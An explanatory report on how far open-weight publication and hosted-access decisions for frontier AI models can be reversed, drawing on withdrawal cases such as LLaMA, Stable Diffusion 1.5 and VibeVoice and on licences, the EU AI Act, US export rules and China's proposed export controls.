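# Reversibility of Open-Weight Release and Default Access Decisions for Frontier AI Models

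## What a release decides and what undoing it would require

Releasing an AI model means giving people outside the company that trained it a way to use it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, do this in two main ways. They can publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as files that anyone can download, or they can keep the weights on servers they control and let people send requests to the model over the internet. A developer may later want to withdraw the release, for example because testers have found a dangerous ability in the model or a government objects. How fully it can do so depends mostly on which method it chose.

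### Weights, open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes a model as consisting of an architecture (the plan of the network), the learned parameters, or weights, that fill in that plan, and the code that runs it. The weights cost the most to produce. According to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026), Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them to process each token, or word fragment. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run such a model without further contact with its developer.

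Running a large open-weight model can require expensive hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, at roughly $25,000 each, even when stored at reduced precision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company offers a compressed version that runs on four newer Nvidia chips. People who don't own such machines can rent them or pay a third-party host to run the model. The cost of hardware therefore keeps some people out, but it gives the developer no control over how everyone else uses the model.

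An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. That definition is slightly too loose for researchers, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) adds the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Neither definition includes the training data, which is where open-weight differs from open-source. The Open Source Initiative asks for the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also asks for the training code, and for information about the data detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. Hardly anyone in the industry meets that standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data information. Amazon's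 free licence for Ergo would also fail the standard, because it is tied to an acceptable use policy.

Once a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer can't recall the model, whether or not it also released the training data. People who object to calling these models "open source" therefore have a fair point, but one with little bearing on reversibility.

A hosted model is one whose weights stay on its provider's servers, so users can reach it only through an app or an interface. The label applies to a single release rather than to a company. OpenAI is known for hosted models, yet in August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of which models scientists mention in their papers, had to mark whole model families as "mixed" for this reason. A single model can also be offered both ways.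 Anyone can download Ergo, and Amazon runs it for paying customers on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models.

### The range of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an evidence review written with advice from more than thirty governments and international bodies. It lists seven levels of access between a model that no outsider can use and one released with its data and code.

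At the closed end, outsiders cannot interact with the model at all. The report's example is Google's Flamingo. Anthropic's Mythos is a recent case close to that end. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the company held it back from public release over cybersecurity concerns and offered it only through a restricted programme. Next comes hosted access, where people use the model only through a particular application, as with the image generator Midjourney v7. One step further, the provider opens an API, which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. Bengio and colleagues give Claude 4 as an example. Amazon (2026) measured Ergo against current closed models, including Claude 4's successor Opus 5.5.

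Fine-tuning through an API is the last level of access on the closed side, and the report's example is GPT-5. The customer supplies examples, and the provider trains an adjusted version of the model and runs it for the customer. This gives outsiders real influence over how the model behaves, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that it can override safeguards even without malicious intent. But the adjusted version also stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can delete it.

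The next level of access is downloadable weights. Examples include Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 in the report, and Ergo and Mistral Large 4 among the releases of late 2026. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, is more open still because it came with weights, data and code, though its licence restricts use. Fully open releases don't have those restrictions. A recent candidate is the national model of a Swiss public consortium, which according to Mozilla released the weights, the data and the training code.

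Among the levels of access, Zhang draws a red line between the fine-tuning API and downloadable weights. This seems the right place for it, because the developer can later withdraw any access it grants short of releasing the weights. Adding data and code to the weights helps outsiders study and rebuild the model, but the developer has already given up control by releasing the weights.

A model's position on the range also indicates less than it seems to about how many people use it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release (whether a part of the system is available) from access (whether people have the money, skill and tools to use it). A free chat app built on a closed model can easily reach more people than open weights that need $200,000 of processors to run.

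### Default access

A developer that keeps its model's weights private must still decide on default access, which is what a user may do with the hosted model without special approval, and under what conditions. The provider sets it through account requirements, age limits, blocked countries and usage caps, and by reserving some capabilities for customers it has vetted. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that the usual debate over API or open weights hides the question of who may obtain a given capability, and on what terms. They want regulators to answer it by sorting systems into three tiers of access. Even if one doubts that proposal, the distinction between releasing weights and setting access terms is still useful, because a provider can serve the same weights to the public on strict terms and to a security laboratory on looser ones.

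The Chinese developer Z.AI made the two decisions separately when it released its model GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened the API, and published the full weights only once its safety evaluations were complete. This is the company's own account, from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Opening the API changed default access, and Z.AI could have reversed it the next day by changing account permissions. Publishing weights, by contrast, exposes a model to ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors all at once, as Tse and colleagues put it, with no mechanism for admitting some and excluding others.

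### The controls that a publisher gives up

The usual account of what sets open models apart goes back to a position paper of February 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, name five distinctive properties, and Zhang was still using the same list two years later. Three of the properties concern what users gain:

- More people can get the model. A publisher may set conditions on who downloads it, but these are hard to enforce, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023.
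- Users can customise it far more freely, and that includes training away its safeguards.
- They can adapt and run it on their own machines, so that hospitals or banks need not send sensitive data to anyone.

The other two concern what the developer loses. It cannot rescind access to copies people already hold, and it cannot monitor or moderate what they do with them.

All five follow from where the computation takes place. A request to a hosted model goes to the provider's servers, where the provider can tie it to an account, run it through a filter, log it, refuse it, and check the answer before sending it back. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own hardware, the request never reaches the provider. The table shows what this means for each of the main controls.

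| Control | Host of a model | Publisher of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Logs requests and looks for patterns of abuse | Sees nothing of local use; may get help from companies that host the model for others |
| Rate limits | Caps how much each account can generate | Has none; only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Account bans | Blocks a user or revokes an access key | Can refuse further downloads from its own page |
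| Safeguard updates | Changes filters, or the model itself, for everyone at once | Can offer a corrected version, which users may ignore |
| Shutdown | Stops running the model | Can stop offering the files |

Toh and Jain add the detection of anomalous activity and the investigation of abuse, both of which require monitoring. Providers also need monitoring to update safeguards, because they learn which filters need work by seeing what gets past them. When Mistral released Large 4, it warned that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to copies that customers run themselves, and that those customers must build their own. Mistral adjusts its own safeguards based on live monitoring, according to the Russian-language news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). A team that runs the weights in its own data centre does not get the original filters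 or the later corrections.

Publishers do have partial substitutes. Kapoor and colleagues note that dedicated hosting companies know which models they run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Tse and colleagues mention watermarking a model's output, adding fingerprints that help trace a modified model to its source, and tracking the altered versions that people post publicly. They concede that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release remain underdeveloped.

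A host could use these controls, but it may not do so effectively. Thieves steal access keys, close monitoring raises privacy objections, and overseeing a popular service costs money.

### Three levels of reversal

"Undoing" a release can mean three things, which differ greatly in difficulty. The developer can stop supply by no longer offering the model, for example by deleting the page from which people downloaded its weights or by shutting down the API of a hosted model. It can disable copies that others already hold, so that they stop working or disappear. Or it can undo the release's effects, which would mean removing the knowledge, derivative models, harm and dependence that came from it.

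Deleting the download page stops the developer from supplying the files, but other people may still share them. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can also remove their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. A more determined person can look for a copy posted elsewhere or get one through peer-to-peer sharing. None of these removals affects copies that people have already downloaded.

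According to Toh and Jain, public repositories hold millions of models, and a substantial share are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of relatively few original releases. Each version works on its own, so it remains usable after the original is deleted.

Shutting down the API is enough to end supply of the model if no other company runs it under contract. No outside copies should then remain, unless someone stole or leaked the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

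Shutting down a hosted model does not reverse all of its effects. Users keep the text and code it produced, and a competitor that trained its own model on those outputs, a practice called distillation, keeps that model. The shutdown may also harm research, since Kapoor and colleagues note that the regular retirement of closed models has made studies that relied on them harder to reproduce.

The main difference between withdrawing an API and withdrawing published weights is the copies that other people hold. The API provider has none to recover, while the publisher of weights may have thousands and no list of who has them. Neither withdrawal does much about effects that have already occurred.

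### Opening later, closing later

A developer that keeps its weights can still publish them later. Mistral previewed Large 4 in early October 2026, trained it for three more weeks with customer feedback, and had put the weights on Hugging Face by 29 October. Stanciuc reports that in those weeks the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, rose from 28% to 41%.

An open-weight release cannot be undone in the same way, so Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional". A publisher can take its files down, ask hosting companies to do the same and keep its next model closed. These steps may well be worth taking because they make the old model harder to find, but they do not restore the control a publisher has over a hosted model. If Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3 first and limited its API to vetted partners afterwards, the limit would have restricted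 only people who had no copy of the weights and no other way to get one.

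## Withdrawing weights that have been published

The effect of deleting a model's download page depends on how widely others have copied the files and which services still fetch them from the original address. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is the clearest example. The AI video company Runway deleted its Hugging Face repository for the model in August 2024, according to a warning by the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*. Runway left a short note that it no longer maintains an organisation page on the site, and gave no reason.

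### From the upload to the hosts

A developer that uploads weights to its own repository can fully reverse the release by deleting them until somebody downloads them, which can happen very quickly. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

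Each download leaves a complete copy on somebody's disk, often without that person meaning to keep one, because common software libraries store a model in a local cache the first time a program loads it. Dhruv Nair explained the effects of Runway's deletion in a post for users of the image-generation library Diffusers. People with the repository in their cache could carry on as before. For everyone else, one way of loading a model failed even if they had their own file of weights, because the library looked up the model's settings at Runway's address. They had to point the library to another repository.

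Deleting published weights does not remove mirrors, which are copies published by others. For example, Comfy-Org hosts a copy of *Stable Diffusion v1.5* whose main file the uploader describes as hash-identical to Runway's. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so matching hashes mean in practice that the files are identical. Mirrors are easy to find. In July 2025, a user who found that the original address no longer worked asked for help on Hugging Face's forum, and a reply named a repository with the same content (aki0327, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*).

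Other people publish compressed versions, which store each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Comfy-Org offers one next to its exact copy. A compressed file has a different hash, so a platform that searched only for exact duplicates would miss it. Compressed versions seem to have outlasted Microsoft's own repositories for Mage-Flow, a 4-billion-parameter image model. The repositories went offline in July 2026, but copies that users had converted to three other formats stayed up. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from an unsigned web notice, *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, which gives no reason for the removal.

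Derivative models vary in how much they depend on the original. An older copy of Hugging Face's page for LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, lists 87 adapters and 15 fine-tuned models. An adapter is a small file of changes that a user loads on top of the base model, so it is useless to anyone who can't find the base. A fully fine-tuned model works without the base. Deleting the base could therefore make some derivatives unusable, but only if the mirrors were deleted too. To find the fully fine-tuned models, a platform could try to infer from a model's weights which base it came from. Tse and colleagues list this as an available tracing method, but add that people can defeat it with some effort.

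Third-party hosts can keep offering a model after its developer deletes it. DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page still listed the model in September 2025, a year after Runway deleted the original repository. In January 2026, Replicate's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page offered it for about 5 cents a run, though the Runway address in its description no longer worked. These hosts evidently no longer need the original repository. A service that keeps fetching files from the developer is more vulnerable to deletions. When the developer of Ornith 1.0 35B deleted one compressed file from its repository, the app market Olares had to withdraw that version temporarily, according to its staff in the support thread *Model Consoles*.

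### Withdrawals and what they left behind

In the earliest well-known case, Meta was trying to enforce a restriction on leaked weights rather than withdraw a public release. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server for a company to complain about. Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, its spokesperson defended the release strategy and said that some people had tried to get round the approval process.

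In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta then asked GitHub to remove one repository and alleged that most of the copies other users had made of it infringed in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Meta's complaint was about "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of the model, so some or all of the 403 may have held only instructions or scripts for getting the weights.

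More than three years later, the smallest LLaMA was still easy to get. A June 2026 copy of the Hugging Face page for *llama-7b*, a third party's upload, shows 189,033 downloads in the previous month. The uploader asks people to use the model only if Meta once approved them. The hosting company Featherless also offered it in April 2026, according to its *llama-7b* page.

The best-documented recent withdrawal is Microsoft's removal of VibeVoice, a speech generator that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four voices. Microsoft (2025) announced the release on 25 August 2025. On 5 September it wrote that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the text-to-speech code. According to a community timeline on GitHub (2025), Microsoft's repository and models had disappeared by 4 September, a backup appeared that day, and the repository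 returned without its code on the 5th. The notes to a Hugging Face mirror, *vibevoice-models*, date the backup of the largest version to one day before Microsoft's removal. In either account, the copy appeared within about a day of the withdrawal, and the model had been public for less than two weeks.

In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection still offered the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version, which showed about 35,000 downloads. Microsoft had withdrawn the large version, but other users still distributed it. In August 2026, Hugging Face still hosted an upload whose owner thanked another user for the source copy.

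Some people copy published models before anyone tries to withdraw them. The *backups* account on Hugging Face keeps spare copies of other developers' models, including the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528. Advance notice of a removal makes copying easier. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models made to recreate the likeness of real people, and gave uploaders a short time before removal. Its users organised an archive, and according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, more than 5,000 of the models ended up on Hugging Face. Civitai was removing models made by others, but a developer that announces a date for withdrawing its own models would face the same problem.

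These cases are limited as evidence because no developer in them is known to have spent months pursuing mirrors host by host. Meta sent takedown requests in the first weeks and later published the weights of newer Llama models itself. Nothing suggests that Runway asked anyone to delete a mirror. The cases therefore show what survives a deletion with little or no follow-up, which is probably more than would survive a sustained effort to remove copies.

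### How many copies a campaign would have to reach

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people hold copies of a withdrawn model, and a campaign removes each copy with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it removes all of them is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the probability that at least one copy survives is about 92%.

Better enforcement helps a good deal when there are only 50 copies. If the campaign has a 99% chance of removing each copy, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 39%. With 500 copies and the same removal rate, it rises to over 99%. To get it below 5%, the probability of removing each copy would need to be about 99.9% for 50 copies and about 99.99% for 500.

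The real number of copies is unknown and, for a popular model, probably far above 500. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face alone. But download counts are a poor guide to the number of holders, because an automated system may fetch the same model many times, and people who copy files from each other aren't counted.

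Independence is a simplification that can overstate or understate the chance that a copy survives. Copies on the same platform tend to disappear together, as GitHub's treatment of Meta's notice showed. If all 50 copies depended on one decision by one company, with a 95% chance of removal, the chance of any surviving would be 5% instead of 92%. The errors that understate survival are more serious, because a single holder who keeps the files on a disconnected drive and ignores every request ensures that the model survives, whatever happens to the other 49 copies. News of a removal can also prompt people to make more copies.

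### What removal at the hosts can still achieve

Withdrawal may still have some effect. The calculation concerns only whether a copy exists anywhere, but most people who use a model also need to find a copy and have a machine that can run it.

For very large models, getting the hardware to run the weights is harder than keeping a copy of them. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up about 1 terabyte. That fits on one external drive, so a determined person can keep a copy indefinitely. To run the model, however, the weights have to fit in the processors' memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need thirteen of them. In practice the owner would probably use two servers of eight, or about $400,000 of processors at the $25,000 apiece mentioned earlier.

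Few casual users will buy the hardware needed to run the largest open models, so most will go through a host. If the main hosts drop a model, these users lose it, even though the files are still in circulation. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and skill. They also regard distribution platforms and companies further downstream as the main remaining points of control once weights are published. Casper and colleagues agree that ending service can make a model much less accessible.

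A company can target casual use of an open-weight model without withdrawing the weights, as Google did with its Gemma family. In November 2025 it removed Gemma from AI Studio, a web tool for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented an accusation and news stories to support it. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* quotes Google's explanation that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there. Developers kept their API access and anyone could still download the weights, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*. Removing the easiest way to use Gemma was a sensible response to the problem Google had described.

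Removing a model from hosting services has a limited effect. A developer has to persuade the hosts to remove it, or a government has to order them to, and two hosts were still selling access to Stable Diffusion 1.5 long after Runway withdrew it. Someone with modest skills can also load the weights from a mirror onto rented processors. Removal therefore deters people who want a ready-made service more than it deters a small, competent team.

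The argument also remains largely untested at the scale where it should work best. None of the withdrawn models described above comes near 2 trillion parameters. LLaMA-7B at 4 bits is about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, so its users never needed a host. Even for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the effect on casual use is hard to measure. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, a community mirror, showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025. That is a lot of continuing use, but without figures for Runway's own repository before the deletion, nobody can work out how many people gave up on the model.

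### What happens as a withdrawn model ages

By November 2025 Hugging Face's counter for the same mirror had fallen 37%, to 2.36 million. The count for the companion model, which fills in parts of a picture, fell further, from 3.31 million to 476,000. Better image models had appeared by then, and Comfy-Org describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations behind and keeps it mainly for purposes such as testing older software. Ageing probably explains part of the decline, though a few automated systems switching to another repository could cause a similar drop.

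But old models can stay popular for a long time. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) counted 4.3 million downloads in 30 days for fifteen notable new releases, including only their official repositories. The Stable Diffusion mirror alone had more than half that many the previous November, although the comparison somewhat favors the old model because most of the new ones had been out for less than the full 30 days. LLaMA-7B shows no clear decline either. The older copy of its page lists 153,491 monthly downloads, compared with 189,033 in June 2026.

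Popularity is the wrong measure for a developer worried about misuse, because a newer model can draw users away from an old one without reducing what the old one can do. A speech model that can imitate a voice well enough to fool someone's relatives over the phone can still do so after a better one comes out. However, once a rival is available, the surviving copies add less to the total danger, because a wrongdoer could use the rival instead. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so a withdrawal may help only for a limited time before another developer publishes something similar.

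Whether the danger itself fades depends mostly on defences. An ability to exploit particular software flaws becomes much less dangerous once people have fixed the flaws. Help with making a pathogen stays just as useful unless defences improve, for example if companies that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for. Tse and colleagues account for this by setting the acceptable level of capability partly according to how well a society can withstand the harm at the time.

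Cheaper hardware can make withdrawal less effective. A model that needs two servers today may run on a single workstation some years from now, and people who kept the files would then no longer need a host that could refuse them.

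## Licences and legal orders after publication

After a developer withdraws a model, the law still applies to the copies that remain. The developer can try to end the holders' permission to use them, and a government can order companies to stop supplying or running the model. Neither step deletes these copies, and an anonymous downloader can ignore a legal demand, but a bank or a cloud company will usually obey it.

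### Ending the permission to use a model

A licence sets out what people may do with material that somebody else owns. Developers often publish weights under one of the four licences in the table, or a similar one. None of the four expressly allows a developer to cancel the permission because it regrets the release.

| Licence | Can the developer end the permission? | What the holder must then do |
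|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | The copyright permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The patent permission ends for anyone who sues over patents in the work | No duty to delete |
| MIT | No clause on duration or revocation | No duty to delete |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Meta may terminate it if the user breaks the terms | Delete the model and stop using it |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | The copyright permission is irrevocable, but the licensor may restrict uses that break the rules | Make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |

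The MIT licence leaves the most room for argument about revocation. An owner might claim that, because the licence has no clause on revocation, the owner can withdraw a permission it gave for free. A user would reply that the permission has no end date and that they have built a product on it. The licence also grants permission to "any person obtaining a copy", which includes somebody who downloads a mirror after the developer has deleted the original. Companies generally treat the permission as permanent.

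Meta has the strongest right of the four, but it can exercise that right only after a breach, and it cannot see what people do with Llama on their own machines. The clause is therefore mainly useful against companies whose products are public.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the OpenRAIL-M licence, which bans a list of harmful uses and obliges anyone who passes on the model, or a derivative of it, to impose the same bans. The licensor also reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but the weights contain no mechanism for doing that, so the right has little practical effect. When Runway deleted its repository, the licence remained in force, and people who already had the files could go on sharing them under its terms.

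It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights, because a training program sets the numbers and no human author chooses them. Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA in its 2023 notice, and GitHub acted on the notice without a court ruling on the question. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a licence is at best a contract, which binds only people who agreed to it and not someone who downloaded LLaMA through BitTorrent without agreeing to anything.

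### New terms for the next model

A developer can choose any licence for its next model, but it normally can't change the terms for people who already received a model under an earlier licence, unless that licence allows the developer to change them. A new licence on the download page is only a new offer, and someone who already has a usable licence has no reason to accept it.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 withheld rights to the image-reading models from companies based in the European Union. Llama 3.1, released two months earlier, had no such exclusion, and European firms kept their rights to it.

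Z.AI tightened its terms in a similar way in the summer of 2026. It had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in mid-June, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The investor Tunguz reports that Z.AI released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under a plain MIT licence on 26 August, but released the flagship GLM-5.3 two days later under its own licence. Under that licence, he writes, companies that run the model as a service for customers and had more than $10 billion in total revenue over any twelve consecutive months must pass a security review by Z.AI before using it commercially. His post does not link to the licence, so his account of its terms may not match the exact wording.

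The condition applies to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Z.AI sells through such companies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentions its presence on Amazon's cloud. For a model of this size, some influence over the biggest hosts is useful. But the review doesn't cover smaller hosts or anyone running GLM-5.2 or the Flash model. The clause would help Z.AI reverse a decision only if Z.AI can also withdraw an approval it has given.

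### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines two terms that correspond closely to the first two levels of reversal, stopping supply and disabling copies. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from the businesses and public bodies using it, to take it out of service or to disable its use.

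Article 93 applies both terms to general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission may request that a provider do any of the following:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the Union;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

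Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make any commitments offered there binding. A provider that fails to comply with a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's original timetable gave the Commission these enforcement powers from 2 August 2026.

These powers still apply when a company gives its model away. Supplying a model in the course of business counts as putting it on the market even if it is free, and the Act's lighter duties for open-source models do not extend to models with systemic risk.

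*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the regulation of open-weight models in Europe and elsewhere, says that nobody can recall such a model after release. This is true of the files, but it may be too pessimistic as a reading of the EU AI Act, which defines recall by what a measure aims to achieve. A provider that made a serious attempt but failed to reach every copy could therefore still have a decent argument that it had complied. It is unclear how much effort the Commission would expect, partly because Article 3 defines recall for AI systems, and a set of weights is only a component of one.

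A provider of downloaded weights that received such a request could take down its files, ask platforms to do the same, and end its contracts with cloud companies that serve European customers. If it had required registration before download, it could also ask everyone registered to delete the model and offer them a safer version. It could insist on deletion by users in breach of a licence like Llama's, but under Apache 2.0 it could only ask users to delete the model.

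Article 93 applies to providers, so it gives the Commission no direct power over someone who only holds a copy. National authorities can separately order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, including one built on somebody else's weights. A European hospital supplier would have to take such an order seriously, but it would probably never reach a hobbyist with the weights on a laptop.

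### Published weights in US export law

The US Export Administration Regulations stop applying to technology once it is published. Technology counts as published when someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and posting it on an open website is enough. A person can therefore send a published file to a colleague abroad without a licence, regardless of what the file can do.

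In January 2025 the Commerce Department made its one attempt at a general control on model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to export, to any country, the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). The department used this total as a rough measure of a model's capability. The rule did not cover open weights.

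Lawyers and commentators differ over how far that exclusion went. A forum post, *The Open Weight Paradox*, argues that every open-weight model qualified automatically, and names Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. In *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the law firm WilmerHale expected many open models to qualify, depending on their licence terms. WilmerHale's reading fits the legal test better, because a licence can restrict dissemination even if anyone may download the files. A model released under the MIT licence clearly qualifies, but one whose licence lets people use the weights and forbids them to pass the files on might not.

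Under the exclusion, a company needed a licence to send the weights of a sufficiently large closed model to a single foreign customer, but weights that a developer had published openly needed none. This made some sense because the rule was meant to prevent theft and diversion of closed models, but it left open release, which is harder to reverse, unrestricted.

The rule was rescinded in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Even if it were still in force, it would not have covered published weights. The department's June 2026 order against Anthropic concerned hosted models, and the Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

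A future law could require developers to get a licence before they publish model weights, but it would probably face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way.

### China's Announcement 48

China has proposed an export control that would apply to weights at the moment of publication. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the national catalogue of technologies whose export the state prohibits or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to the official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement 48, 2026). *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six proposed prohibitions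 and 17 restrictions among the AI entries. Exporters of a restricted technology would need a licence.

For open weights, the main entry is a restriction on the core technology of large models. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- **Training compute of at least 10^26 operations.** This is the old American figure. ChinaTalk knew of no released Chinese model that had reached it by 20 October, and put the largest at about a fifth of that amount.
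- **At least 2 trillion parameters.** ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above the line: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.
- **A "global leading" level.** The draft explains this as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

The third test is the loosest. ChinaTalk points out that the draft names no ranking body, and that a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough. GLM-5.3 has fewer than 2 trillion parameters but could still qualify through such a ranking. The parameter test is clearer but easier to avoid, since a developer can build a model slightly under the limit. Besides finished weights, the entry covers important intermediate checkpoints, source code, architecture designs and methods for training and running models faster, according to Jincheng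 Tongda & Neal.

Other entries in the draft depend on a model's training data. The draft would prohibit the export of models that are offered as a service and were trained on China's "core data", and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The restriction would not apply if the important data was lawfully public, or if it made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met further conditions, such as keeping it out of the model's answers. The Straits Times presented the 2-trillion-parameter test as an additional condition for models trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads the size test and the data test as independent, so that a model could need a licence for its size alone.

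#### Registration before the rules are final

The restrictions are still proposals, but a duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must tell MOFCOM who will receive it, where, for what purpose and at what expected price. The duty applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
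- licenses domestic technology for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology;
- does anything else that MOFCOM tells exporters to register.

It includes exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

The named cases do not include open-sourcing, though publishing weights under a licence that foreigners may use looks much like the second case. ChinaTalk points out that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, and suspects that this refers to open-source releases. On 20 November, the American law firm Akin still described the range of activities that companies must register as unsettled (*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

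#### What publication changes

MOFCOM proposes to exclude from the controls technology that has already entered the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers. The rules would therefore not affect people abroad who hold weights that a Chinese developer had already published. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) similarly concludes that the draft does not by itself require anyone to stop using a model they have downloaded. The exclusion also gives developers a reason to release models above the thresholds before the rules become final, and ChinaTalk expects that some may rush to do so.

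After that, publishing the weights of a restricted model would need a licence. In answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, with clearance more or less on filing. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, finds it unclear what this would mean in practice. The state would at least learn of a release before it happens, and the final rules would have to settle whether officials could use that notice to stop it. Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, not for those on the prohibited list.

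Access through an API, an app, a website or online software would fall outside the control on large models, even if a restricted model produced the answers. According to IT之家's text, the control depends on whether restricted technology leaves China. A company that installs its model on foreign servers is exporting the technology and needs a licence, though an automatic one may be available if the servers are its own. Delivering weights to a foreign customer is also an export, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that keeping the intellectual property does not change this. The ministry also exempts "lightweight" models that run on a customer's own device, but it has not defined the term in detail.

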